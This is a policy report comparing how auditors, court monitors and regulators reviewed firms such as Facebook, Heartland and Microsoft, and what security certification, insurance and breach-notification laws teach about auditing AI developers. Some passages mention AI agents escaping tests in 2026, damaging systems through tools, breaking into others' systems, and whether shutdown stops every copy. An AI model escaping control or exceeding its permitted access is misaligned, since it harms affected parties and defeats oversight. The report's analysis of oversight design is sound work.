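Outside reviewers have often missed serious failures at firms that hired them and helped decide what they would check. They did better when they tested the firm's systems against a specific standard and reported to someone who could act on the results. Most audits now planned for AI developers let the developer choose the auditor, and few have a clear standard yet.

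A firm can hire an assessor, a court can set up a monitor as part of a judgment, or a regulator can send its own inspectors. The table gives an example of each.

| | Assessor | Monitor | Regulator's inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | PwC at Facebook, under the 2012 order | Microsoft's technical committee, under the 2002 decree | The EU AI Office's tests of AI models |
| Who chooses | Facebook, subject to the FTC's approval | The government picked one member, Microsoft another, and those two picked the third | The regulator |
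| Who pays | Facebook | Microsoft | The public |
| What the reviewer may see | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Source code, documents and staff | The model, and source code if necessary |
| Who reads the report | Facebook and the FTC; the public gets a redacted copy | The government plaintiffs | The regulator itself |

### Facebook's clean reports

The FTC's 2012 order required Facebook to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, according to the Daily Herald. The civil-liberties group EPIC says Cambridge Analytica collected its data on Facebook users between 2014 and 2016. PwC's second and third assessments covered those years.

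PwC concluded that Facebook's controls worked well enough in the two years to February 2017 "to provide reasonable assurance to protect the privacy of covered information". MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* points out that Facebook had known about Cambridge Analytica since 2015. The public version of PwC's report, 54 heavily redacted pages, does not show whether Facebook told PwC. Either PwC was depending on Facebook to report its own failures and was not told, or it was told and still judged the controls adequate.

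In June 2015, FTC staff asked how PwC's assessments of Facebook had covered the companies that Facebook had bought. PwC addressed its reply to Facebook, which it called "our client", and left Facebook to pass it on to the agency (Facebook, 2015). PwC explained that it had excluded affiliates that operated independently, except where they used Facebook's own privacy controls.

Emails that EPIC (2018) obtained show that staff still had doubts about the scope of the 2017 assessment. Facebook had by then added a control for acquisitions, so their questions may have helped. But staff were spending their time finding out what PwC had examined, and Cambridge Analytica's data came through an app, not an acquisition.

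In 2019, by contrast, PwC found that Facebook lacked an adequate procedure for handling privacy incidents, including misuse of data by outsiders, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. PwC could not finish the review, but wrote that it would have judged Facebook's controls ineffective.

PwC probably found more problems in 2019 because it looked harder, now that the FTC had reopened its investigation and Congress had questioned Mark Zuckerberg. It is less likely, though possible, that Facebook's controls had got worse since 2017. The report reached Facebook in June, a month before the $5 billion settlement, so it confirmed what the FTC already believed.

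### Why the assessors relied on Facebook's own account

*Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains how a company could pass such a review so easily. Gray, who used to work at the FTC, found that Google and Facebook had both chosen a type of review called an attestation. In an attestation, the company's managers write assertions about their privacy programme and select the criteria for judging it. The assessor then looks for evidence that supports the assertions. If the managers have overlooked a problem, their assertions will not cover it, and the assessor has no reason to look for it.

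Google's assertions can be summarised as seven points, including that it had a written privacy programme, employees working on it and a process for assessing risks. To confirm them, the assessor noted that Google had a published privacy policy and gave some employees privacy training. The public version of the first report was 22 pages long and covered all of Google's products together. The report also covered the period when Google was secretly tracking Safari users, for which the company paid a penalty in 2012, but the public version does not mention the tracking.

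Gray uses passwords to show how reviewing documents differs from real testing. A document reviewer checks that the company has a rule requiring strong passwords, while a tester tries to set up an account with a weak one. But auditors can use "testing" to mean only asking an employee whether the rule exists.

FTC officials had expected much more. One predicted that an audit might take six months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. But the orders asked for an "assessment" without defining the word, and IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* notes that an assessment, unlike an audit, lets the company set its own standard. Former FTC commissioner William Kovacic blamed a lack of money, telling reporters, "We've been trying to do it on the cheap."

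Gray had only redacted reports, so the full versions may describe more testing than she saw. But it is hard to believe that anyone thoroughly tested what apps could collect from Facebook, since the FTC had described that weakness in its original case.

### A stricter order for the next assessor

Under the 2019 settlement Facebook still chooses and pays its assessor, with the FTC's approval. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) changed most of the other terms:

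- No finding may rest mainly on what Facebook's managers say. The assessor must list the evidence and explain why it is sufficient.
- The assessor must identify gaps and weaknesses in the programme.
- The FTC can demand the assessor's documents within ten days, and the assessor may not withhold them as confidential or legally privileged.
- Facebook cannot dismiss the assessor unless its board's independent privacy committee agrees. The committee meets the assessor every quarter, partly without managers in the room.
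- When Facebook confirms that an outsider has misused the data of 500 or more users, it must tell both the assessor and the FTC within 30 days.

The order also extends the assessments to WhatsApp.

The consulting firm Protiviti carried out the first assessment under these terms, covering the six months to April 2021. Its 230-page report was far more critical than PwC's early ones. Protiviti found the programme's structure sensible but concluded that "substantial additional work is required", according to *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021). A six-month-old programme will naturally have gaps, but PwC had passed Facebook's earlier one when it was just as new.

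Facebook and the FTC had redacted the details of the gaps, so the public could not learn what they were. The FTC had access to those details, and it relied on the assessor's findings in 2023 when it accused Meta of violating the order. It wanted to stop Meta from releasing new or modified products until an assessor was satisfied with the privacy programme, according to Fortune's *Breaking down the FTC's bombshell Meta accusations* (2023). Meta replied that the FTC had acted just before the assessor was due to report on Meta's improvements.

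That reply suggests a drawback of useful assessments, which is that employees will probably be more guarded with the assessor if they know the regulator may use the report against their company. The order's requirement that Facebook disclose every material fact is meant to prevent this, but an assessor cannot easily tell what somebody has left out.

### Payment-card assessors

Large retailers and payment processors must pass a yearly review under the card industry's own security standard, conducted by a reviewer they hire from an approved list. Heartland, which processed card payments for about 250,000 merchants, passed its review on 30 April 2008. Thieves began copying card numbers from its network about two weeks later, Kaplan reports in *Change of heart*, and eventually took nearly 130 million records.

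The thieves were already inside Heartland's network at the time of the review, though the dates make it look as if the breach began just afterward. *Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010) describes how they used a flaw in an eight-year-old web form to enter the company's office network in late 2007, then spent almost six months trying to reach the payment system. Heartland had passed several reviews while the flaw existed.

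Heartland's assessor was Trustwave, the largest firm in the business. Trustwave also passed the retailer Target in September 2013, weeks before hackers installed the software that stole Target's customer data. *Clean reviews preceded Target's data breach, and others* (2014), an investigation by the Minneapolis *Star Tribune*, found at least six other companies that were breached after Trustwave gave them clean reviews. Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, said the assessors had missed one of its data centres. A former Trustwave assessor said that somebody earning $100,000 could add $30,000 to $50,000 in bonuses by completing as many reviews as possible. Heartland's contract with Trustwave barred it from suing over the review.

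A list of clients that suffered breaches does not prove that their assessor was careless. If an assessor passed 2,000 companies a year and 1% of them suffered a breach within a year, however good the review was, 20 of its clean reports would be followed by a breach. A fair test would compare the assessor's clients with similar companies that used a stricter assessor. Nobody outside the industry could make that comparison, because Visa and MasterCard kept secret which assessor had reviewed which retailer.

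A careful review might also have missed the flaw. Carr himself doubted that a better assessment would have prevented the theft. The investigators who came in later knew there had been a break-in, and they still needed six weeks to find out how it happened.

The card industry's defence, that a company that suffers a breach was never really compliant, is harder to accept because it means no breach can count against the standard. Investigators usually do find after a breach that the company had broken some part of the standard, and Visa and MasterCard removed Heartland from their lists of compliant companies after its breach. The security consultant Rich Mogull replied that the industry should either stop passing such companies or admit that the standard was imperfect.

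### Microsoft's and Google's monitors

The technical committee that supervised Microsoft had better access than any of these assessors had. Its three members had to be software experts. The decree gave them an office on Microsoft's campus, access to source code and the right to interview employees, and let them hire engineers at Microsoft's expense.

The committee's most important work was checking the documents that were supposed to let other companies build servers for Windows PCs. Its engineers tried to write working software from the documents and compared the documents with what Windows did. Each mismatch was a specific error for Microsoft to correct, and the government regularly told the judge how many remained. The committee found the errors it was looking for, but correcting them took years.

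The decree against Microsoft barred the government from using the committee's findings as evidence in court, so enforcers who wanted to punish the company would have had to prove the violation again by other means.

The European Commission tried a similar arrangement, requiring Microsoft to pay for a trustee who could examine the company's documents, staff and source code independently of the Commission. In 2007 a European court annulled these parts of the arrangement because the Commission had no authority to give its investigative powers to an outsider or to make Microsoft pay for the trustee. The AI Act avoids this problem by expressly allowing the Commission to appoint experts to evaluate a model.

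According to the National Law Review, Judge Brinkema's ruling in the Google ad tech case provides for a monitor with access to Google's documents, employees and source code, supported by a technical committee and a compliance officer. Google must also provide an auction file for every ad, which should let the monitor have an engineer rerun a sample of auctions and look for results that do not fit the rules. It will probably be a year or more before anyone can judge the monitor's work.

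The committee in the Google Search case has a harder job, because it has to work out the data-sharing terms before it can check whether Google follows them. The judgment left those terms unfinished, which partly explains the committee's delays.

### Inspection by regulators

Regulators have seldom inspected large technology firms' systems themselves, so there is less evidence about how well this works. Gray mentions one informative case, in which Ireland's data-protection authority examined Facebook in 2011 and 2012 and required 45 specific privacy changes. Facebook told the FTC that this review had given its privacy work "a substantial boost". Facebook had some reason to flatter its regulators, but PwC's early reports produced nothing similar. The Irish inspection did not prevent the Cambridge Analytica affair either.

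An inspector from a regulator does not depend on the firm for next year's contract. The usual problem is that there are too few inspectors, and the AI Office's small staff has to cover every large AI developer that sells in Europe.

### What separated the useful reviews from the others?

Five conditions explain most of the difference in what auditors and monitors found: access to systems as well as documents, technical staff, independence from the firm, a defined standard, and reports that went to someone with the power to act on them. Microsoft's committee met nearly all of them. PwC's early reports on Facebook went to the FTC, which could act on them, but they fell short on access, independence and a defined standard.

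A reviewer's independence depends less on who pays it than on who can choose and dismiss it. Microsoft paid for the committee that reviewed it, and Facebook paid Protiviti, yet both reviewers found many problems. Microsoft could choose only one of the committee's three members, and Facebook needed its independent directors' approval to dismiss Protiviti.

The best evidence on this point comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Esther Duflo and colleagues had some factories hire their own pollution auditors as usual. Other factories got auditors whom the researchers assigned at random, paid from a central fund and sometimes checked. The assigned auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the pay and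 the checks together, so it cannot show which mattered most. A second person could also check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney, an advantage that AI auditors lack.

### Do the planned AI audits meet these conditions?

Illinois' SB 315 calls for yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028. Because this is a state law, the results should reach someone with some power to act on them. The standard that auditors will apply is more doubtful. Laws of this kind mostly let each developer write its own safety framework. An auditor who only checks whether the developer followed it would be in much the same position as PwC, and a developer that had promised little would pass easily. The audit would be more useful if the auditor also had to identify gaps in the framework, as Facebook's assessor has had to do since 2019.

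A yearly review is also slow for this industry. A developer that passes in January and releases new models in March, June and September may have replaced everything the auditor examined before the next visit. The FRONTIER Act, which has not passed, would address this with continuous assessment of the very largest developers. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (September 2026), Saxena noted that one of the eleven bills would require outside audits of advanced AI developers, but that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

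The White House accord is weaker than the Illinois law on almost every condition. Each company picks its own external auditor, and must do so a month before the deadline for minimum internal standards, so the auditors may start before they have standards to audit against. The results go to a committee of the company's board. This resembles Facebook's privacy committee, except that Facebook's operates under an order that the FTC can enforce. The accord would not require a company to give its auditor full access to its models, though a company could still choose to.

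Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators could match Microsoft's committee in access and technical skill. If OpenAI learned of the July attack only from Hugging Face, as California alleges, an evaluator reading the test logs that week might have noticed it sooner, but asking OpenAI for a list of known incidents would not have revealed it.

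The evaluators' main weakness is that they have little power over developers. The promise is voluntary, so a developer could end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding. Even an evaluator that takes no money may depend on the developer, because its research requires access to the newest models, which only a few companies can provide. A fixed term and a right to warn a regulator without the developer's permission would help. There is also no agreed standard for what evaluators should look for, although that matters less when their job is to notice the unexpected.

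### Should private bodies do the auditing?

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the most developed argument for private auditing. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly to such a fast-changing technology. He proposes that the government authorise several private bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A developer could choose to join one. If the body certified that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing its models.

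This has advantages over existing laws. A private body can pay engineers more than a government agency can, and several bodies can try different methods while nobody knows which works best. Ball would also have them oversee the whole company, including models it uses only internally, which laws aimed at released models tend to miss. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, followed a similar plan, under which the state's attorney general would approve the private bodies.

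The payment-card industry's experience is an objection to Ball's plan for government-authorised bodies. The industry had well over a hundred approved assessors competing for clients, and a client that only needs a certificate has reason to prefer a quick, cheap assessor. Ball's plan includes safeguards against bodies competing by lowering their standards, and a government can presumably stop authorising a lax one. But it first has to recognise that the body is lax, which takes some of the expertise the plan was meant to supply. The card industry's council had been grading its assessors since 2008, yet after the Target breach Trustwave was still not on its list of firms that needed to improve.

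An auditor's mistakes matter more when its approval gives a company legal protection. In 2015 Maureen Ohlhausen, an FTC commissioner, argued that the agency should not fault the security of LifeLock, an identity-protection company, when an outside assessor had approved it. If that view had prevailed, Facebook could have used PwC's clean reports as a defence over Cambridge Analytica. Ball's protection is narrower because it covers only misuse by customers. A certified developer could still be sued if its own agents broke out of a test.

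A second California bill, AB 1405, would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register alone would not have stopped Trustwave, which was on an approved list throughout. The register would be more useful if it also recorded which auditor had passed which developer and what went wrong afterwards. Reporters could not get the equivalent information from the card companies in 2014.

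## Did security standards, liability and insurance make software safer?

Auditors need a standard to work from, but a product that meets the standard can still be easy to attack. The US government spent three decades certifying the security of operating systems, then stopped because the benefit did not justify the cost. Later standards applied to many more firms, but there is hardly any evidence on whether those firms suffered fewer break-ins. Liability and insurance helped companies pay for break-ins but did much less to prevent them.

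### What the Orange Book tested

Computer security became a serious problem in the 1960s, when time-sharing first let several people use one machine at once, as the former intelligence lawyer Stewart Baker recounts in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. Until then, an agency could protect a computer by locking the room. Now US military agencies had to stop users without a security clearance from reading secret files on the same computer. In 1983 the Defense Department published criteria, known as the Orange Book, for judging whether a commercial product could do this, and a centre at the National Security Agency tested products against them.

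The ratings ran from C1, the weakest, to A1. A C2 product had to identify each user, control who could open which files and record what users did. A B1 product also had to label files by secrecy and stop programs from copying secret information into files that people with a lower clearance could read. For A1, the maker also had to verify the design mathematically.

Evaluators checked whether a product had these features and how far anyone could trust them to work. The second was harder to judge because software is too complex to test in every situation. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) explains that evaluators therefore relied on indirect evidence, such as documentation and careful working methods. Of two identical products, the one whose developers had top-secret clearances and wrote extensive documentation would get a much better rating.

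Makers and evaluators soon disagreed about what the criteria meant. Lipner (2015), who reviewed the Orange Book before publication and later led Microsoft's secure-development programme, describes these disputes in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. An early draft had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a likely C2 product. In 1984 it received only the lower C1 rating, apparently because a new file could still contain data from a deleted one. Evaluators also demanded design documents that the Orange Book had not clearly required. Companies hired people to write these documents, but their own engineers did not use them.

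The Defense Department expected makers to start at C2 and then earn higher ratings. But of the 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, only 15 were at B2 or above. Commercial customers did not want secrecy labels, and in a navy experiment the labels made email almost unusable. In 1990 Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled a high-security system because too few people would buy it.

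The government settled for a lower security rating, C2. Under the slogan "C2 by '92", it required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 products. The number of certified products rose, and most makers had their standard operating systems certified, so agencies got C2 products even if they didn't care about the rating.

### Why certified products were out of date

A certificate covered one version of a product in one configuration. The C2 rating for Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a computer with no network connection and no removable disks, according to Schneier on Security's *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World* (2001), and few offices used Windows that way.

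In 1999 an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book and its European counterpart. The maker writes a "security target" describing what the product is supposed to protect and how, and a laboratory checks whether the product does so. In the mid-2000s an official of the US scheme estimated that a basic evaluation took four to six months and cost $100,000 to $170,000, and that evaluating an operating system took one to two years and cost $300,000 to $750,000.

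Makers often could not complete the security target until late in development, which delayed the start of the evaluation. If a firewall is sold for three years and its evaluation ends 18 months after release, it is uncertified for half that time. Federal buyers had to choose between a certified product that was nearly obsolete and a current one that nobody had tested, as Kash (2007) describes in *Faulty criteria*.

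The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, criticised the US scheme for having no evidence that certification improved security, according to Route Fifty's *GAO* (2006). According to the scheme, certification had led to new or better security features in about 40% of the products it evaluated. In Jackson's *The Common Criteria* (2007), Richard Smith, a computer scientist who had worked on evaluations for a security company, said that evaluated products were more secure. He thought makers mainly doubted whether evaluation was worth the money.

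But Lipner reports that when researchers began looking for flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, they found that certified products resisted attacks no better than others. This is consistent with Smith, because a maker can add a better login screen and still leave in a programming error that lets an attacker bypass the login.

In 2014 the US scheme stopped certifying whole operating systems and limited itself to narrow tests of particular features. Baker calls the whole approach "at best a partial success". Lipner thinks it did more harm than good, partly because it led researchers to spend years on secrecy labels. The features that C2 required are now common, but makers might have added them anyway.

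### Three later designs

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, which the US standards agency published in 2014, is a voluntary guide that firms use to compare their current security with the security they want and to plan improvements. The payment-card standard has 12 requirements, which banks and card companies impose by contract on anyone who handles card payments. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes security a condition of sale for most software and connected devices. Makers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and generally must provide security updates for at least five years.

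| | NIST framework | Payment-card standard | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use since | 2014 | 2004 | Main duties start in December 2027 |
| Incentive | Reputation, contracts, legal protection in some US states | Penalty fees; loss of the right to take cards | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover; removal from sale |
| Who checks | Often nobody outside the firm | The firm itself, or an outside assessor for large firms | Usually the maker; an outside body for some riskier products |
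| Evidence of fewer break-ins | No reliable measure | No reliable measure | None yet |

Firms have little incentive to follow the NIST framework, so some states have added one. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) discusses an Ohio law that gives businesses legal protection after a data breach if they had appropriate controls, such as those in the framework. But a court may have to decide whether a firm really followed the framework, which leaves most choices to its users. The government also knows little about how widely firms use it. In 2020 the GAO found that most of the federal agencies responsible for critical industries had no way to measure this.

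The payment-card standard has stronger incentives, but firms could often get a certificate without meeting it. Assessors passed Heartland and Target, and automated scanning was also unreliable. The computer scientists Sazzadur Rahaman, Gang Wang and Danfeng Yao tested six approved scanning services on a website with deliberate flaws, and none fully followed the industry's own rules. They then scanned 1,203 shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from certification. The study shows that enforcement was poor, but it does not show whether compliant sites were safer.

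The Cyber Resilience Act avoids two of the Orange Book's problems. It doesn't depend on buyers wanting security, since makers that ignore it cannot legally sell their products in the EU. It also requires makers to provide updates after the sale, when most flaws come to light. But most makers will certify their own products. The Act's effect will also be hard to measure, because a company that improves a product for Europe will probably sell the same version elsewhere, leaving no unimproved version for comparison. The Act covers software that people install but largely leaves out services that run only on the provider's computers, as most leading chatbots do.

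### What RAND learned from seven security regimes

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues at the think tank RAND compared seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to learn how to protect AI developers' systems from theft and sabotage. They also interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security industry, though few worked at AI developers. They could not say which regime produced the best security because regulated firms publish so little about their break-ins, so their conclusions are mostly about what makes firms comply.

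The clearest lesson is that someone other than the firm has to check whether it meets security standards. The US health department at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess how well they protected medical records. When it began to audit a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors also certified themselves until audits in 2019 found that some did not use multifactor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in. The Pentagon now requires outside assessments for many contracts.

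A regulator also needs enough staff and up-to-date rules. The health department's team of investigators shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while reports of breaches rose. The cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than a decade without an update, and Congress let the whole programme lapse in 2023. Flexible rules suited varied sites better than detailed ones, but they required risk assessments that small clinics struggled to do.

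For AI developers, Mitch and colleagues set out four options:

- Congress could require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards. Government inspectors would check them and hire hackers to attempt break-ins, and the regulator could suspend a developer's operations.
- Federal agencies could restrict themselves to models from developers that had passed a security review.
- The industry could certify its own members.
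- Developers could regulate themselves, while the government shared intelligence and helped them to vet staff and test their defences.

RAND rates the first option highest for both security and cost to the industry. It does not recommend any single option for every situation, but says strict government rules may be justified if policymakers believe AI could cause a catastrophe. The ratings are the researchers' judgement because there were no data on outcomes to support them. The evidence on self-certification is stronger, and it weighs against the fourth option and any industry scheme that lets members assess their own compliance.

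Government purchasing rules could give AI risk standards some force without a new regulator. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) draws on cybersecurity to show how. But Lipner concludes that the government was never a big enough customer to change how computer makers built their products. A leading AI developer with many millions of other customers might give agencies a specially secured version and change little else.

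### Why insurers did not reward good security

Fire insurers give discounts for sprinklers because they know from records of many fires that sprinklers help. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how cyber insurance could grow and similarly reward good computer security. The reasoning, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, was that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, charge careful firms less and update their terms every year, much faster than a government could change a regulation.

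Liability created the demand for insurance. After California began requiring firms to tell people when their data was stolen, victims sued, and firms bought insurance to cover their legal costs. In a 2015 survey, those costs averaged $1.07 million per breached firm, more than the cost of investigating the breach. But insurers mostly did not offer discounts for good security.

One reason was that insurers lacked data. Firms kept many incidents secret, and attackers changed their methods, so insurers could not predict next year's claims well from last year's. A surge in ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020. Insurers also had a reason not to investigate incidents too closely, because people suing their customers might obtain the results.

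Insurers also found it hard to judge a customer's security. Most sent a long questionnaire rather than having an engineer inspect the customer's systems. A firm could truthfully answer that it used multifactor authentication even if it had forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts. An insurer that inspected every customer properly would have had to charge more than competitors that only sent a form. Most insurers therefore based premiums on the customer's revenue and industry, so a firm that improved its security often paid the same as before.

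Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI. They add that many businesses use the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once, and insurers will probably exclude or cap such losses. They want the government to require tests, audits and incident reports instead of relying on lawsuits.

California has already moved away from liability and toward transparency for AI developers. In 2024 its governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some developers liable for harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, has described SB 53 as more focused on transparency, according to an essay from the Institute for Law & AI. The EU, by contrast, is extending liability for software in general. Its revised product-liability law, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so an injured person does not have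 to prove that the maker was careless.

### The case for insuring AI developers anyway

Even without precise prices, insurers can influence customers by refusing to cover them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with making multifactor authentication a normal precaution. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers sometimes demand it. An insurer does not need much data to see that a stolen password alone should not give access to a customer's whole network. It is unclear how many firms would have adopted multifactor authentication anyway.

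A better reply is that a frontier developer is a very different customer from a dental practice. Suppose a thorough inspection costs $100,000. No insurer would spend that on a dental practice that pays $3,000 a year in premiums, but an insurer could easily spend it on a developer that pays $10 million. American nuclear insurers, which cover a small number of plants for very large sums, send their own engineers to inspect the plants.

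Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, wants to make liability insurance compulsory for developers. An insurer that overlooked a danger would lose its own money, whereas an auditor hired by the developer might lose only some reputation. Compulsory insurance would work only if courts could make developers pay for harm, since otherwise there would be little to insure, as Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*.

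Compulsory insurance is a reasonable idea for accidents that cost millions or a few billion dollars, but it is less convincing for a catastrophe. If a policy pays at most $1 billion and a disaster costs $100 billion, the insurer has reason to prevent only the first 1% of the damage. Insurers also still have almost no past losses to estimate the risk from. Start-ups are competing to help them price it, according to an employee of one such start-up writing for the Institute for Law & AI, but the history of cyber insurance gives little reason to expect quick success. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a proper way to verify customers' security, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

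### Would an AI test written now still be useful in two years?

A fixed test of a model's dangerous abilities would probably go out of date quickly. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points out that new models arrive every few months and can make earlier risk assessments obsolete. A Common Criteria security evaluation, like a yearly audit, could finish after the developer had replaced the model.

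Another problem is that a safety rating applies only to the configuration tested. A chatbot's answers to dangerous questions reveal little about what the same model will do as an agent with internet access and a week to work. A rating based on the chatbot alone would have the same limit as Windows NT's, which covered only computers without a network connection. The agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 did their damage by using tools, so testing them with a list of forbidden questions would not have caught them.

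Some tests should become outdated more slowly, such as whether an outsider can steal the model or whether a shutdown command stops every copy, because these questions will matter for any future model. A standard can also set a goal for testers without fixing their method. If it requires skilled people to try to break in every six months, they will use whatever methods attackers are using at the time.

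The other way to keep a standard from going out of date is to regulate the process. Some developers cite ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't specify what a particular model must score. Such a standard can stay relevant through many generations of models. But it can also reward paperwork, as the Orange Book did, or let assessors accept a company's description of its own controls, as PwC did.

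A security process can make software safer if developers take it seriously. After worms spread through Windows in the early 2000s, Microsoft made its engineers look for likely attacks during design and check their code before release. By Microsoft's own count, which includes only publicly disclosed flaws, Windows Vista had 66 in its first year, compared with 119 for Windows XP in the same period after its release. Microsoft was also responding to angry customers, and a firm that adopts the same process only to get a certificate might benefit much less.

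Developers' own safety frameworks combine both approaches, describing a process for testing models and setting thresholds at which the developer will add protection. Since each developer chooses its own thresholds, a framework is rather like a security target under the Common Criteria. Mitch and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft refer to quite different security standards. AI Frontiers argues that developers learn too little from other industries when writing these frameworks, and suggests that they make a named person responsible for each type of risk, as banks do.

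The National Research Council's 1991 proposal may suit AI better than the system the Council criticised. Independent experts would review a product's design before release, and the maker would then correct flaws as users reported them. This is quicker than a full evaluation and keeps up with new versions. It also exposes the first users to more risk, which is acceptable for a spreadsheet but not for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. A developer would still need to test for such dangers before release, even if the test were imperfect.

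Regulators should also be careful about attaching penalties to the first version of a test. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* describes a project in which Baker warned that early choices are hard to undo. In cybersecurity and bank stress tests, regulators may use results more to learn about risks than to punish firms. Microsoft sells AI and would benefit from lenient rules, but the Orange Book supports the warning, since it included secrecy labels before anyone knew whether they would be used.

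### Did cyber rules help innovation?

Stewart Gloster and Bruce (2025), in *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, argue that security standards, liability and insurance did make software safer. Stewart Gloster was a senior White House cybersecurity official. Their main example is "zero trust", a design in which a network checks every request for access, even from a computer already inside it. They say government guidance and purchasing rules helped it develop, and that a federal law requiring agencies to assess their systems made security a priority in design.

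They cite no study, and the dates only partly support them. The analyst John Kindervag popularised the term "zero trust" in 2010, and Google redesigned its own network on similar lines after hackers broke in. NIST published its main guidance in 2020, and the White House ordered federal agencies to adopt the design in 2021. So the rules probably spread a good idea that companies had already developed in response to attacks. That is still useful, because a safe design does little good if only a few firms use it.

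The Orange Book prescribed a design to makers before customers had tried it. An AI rule would be less likely to waste researchers' time if it required a precaution that some developers already used successfully, such as limiting which employees can copy a model.

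## Did breach-reporting laws work, and are AI incident rules built like them?

Laws that require firms to tell people when their data is stolen probably reduced identity theft a little, though some researchers find no effect. AI incident rules take their deadlines and confidentiality provisions from these laws. However, a firm that reports a data breach is usually the victim of a break-in, while an AI developer may have to report that its own agent broke into somebody else's system.

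### From California to fifty states

California passed the first breach-notification law in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. It requires a firm that loses Californians' personal data to tell the people affected. In 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint had to admit that it had sold personal records to fraudsters, and other states began to pass similar laws. By the end of 2009, 45 states had one. Alabama and South Dakota were the last states to pass one, in 2018. Congress has passed reporting duties for particular industries, such as health care, but no general breach law.

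Breach-reporting laws are meant to tell people when their data has been stolen so that they can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit report so that nobody can open an account in their name. The laws are also meant to encourage firms to invest more in security to avoid the embarrassment of reporting a breach.

States adopted breach-reporting laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) makes this comparison using complaints that victims filed with the FTC between 2002 and 2009. After adjusting for differences in income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud, it estimates that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average.

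The estimate is not very precise. In a draft, Romanosky and colleagues put the reduction in identity theft at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%, and found that stricter laws did no better than lenient ones. They also checked whether states with rising identity theft had passed laws sooner, which could have skewed the result, and found that they had not. Whether a law passed seems to have depended heavily on chance. A co-author of California's bill, for example, later listed a spelling error among the reasons it became law.

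The size of the effect is harder to believe than its direction. The complaints cover every kind of identity theft, including stolen wallets, and company breaches caused at most 35% of the cases with a known cause. For all identity theft to fall by 6.1%, the part caused by breaches would have had to fall by at least 17%. That is a large drop to attribute to notification letters, which many people ignore. After the ChoicePoint breach, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected accepted the free credit monitoring they were offered.

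### Which parts of the laws helped?

State laws differ in whom a firm must tell, how soon, and about what. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2024) used FTC data up to 2020 to estimate the effect of each provision separately. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states that had not.

The basic duty to notify customers reduced identity-theft reports by 5.6%, close to the older estimate. A duty to notify the state's attorney general or a similar regulator reduced them by 9.6%. The largest reduction, 11.5%, came from laws that required firms to disclose the theft of encrypted data if the thieves also took the key. Giving customers a right to sue reduced identity-theft reports by only 3.4%.

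However, identity-theft reports rose by 4.9% where a state made firms disclose even breaches they considered harmless. Kesari suggests that an exemption for low-risk breaches gives firms a reason to investigate, and that firms able to investigate properly are also likely to have better security. Alternatively, the extra notification letters may have prompted more people to file complaints, though he finds little evidence for that.

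A fixed deadline appears to have reduced reports by 9.3%, but this is the least reliable of these figures because states with a deadline matched their comparison groups much worse than the states in the other tests did. Most of the deadlines were also between 45 and 90 days, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a 72-hour deadline.

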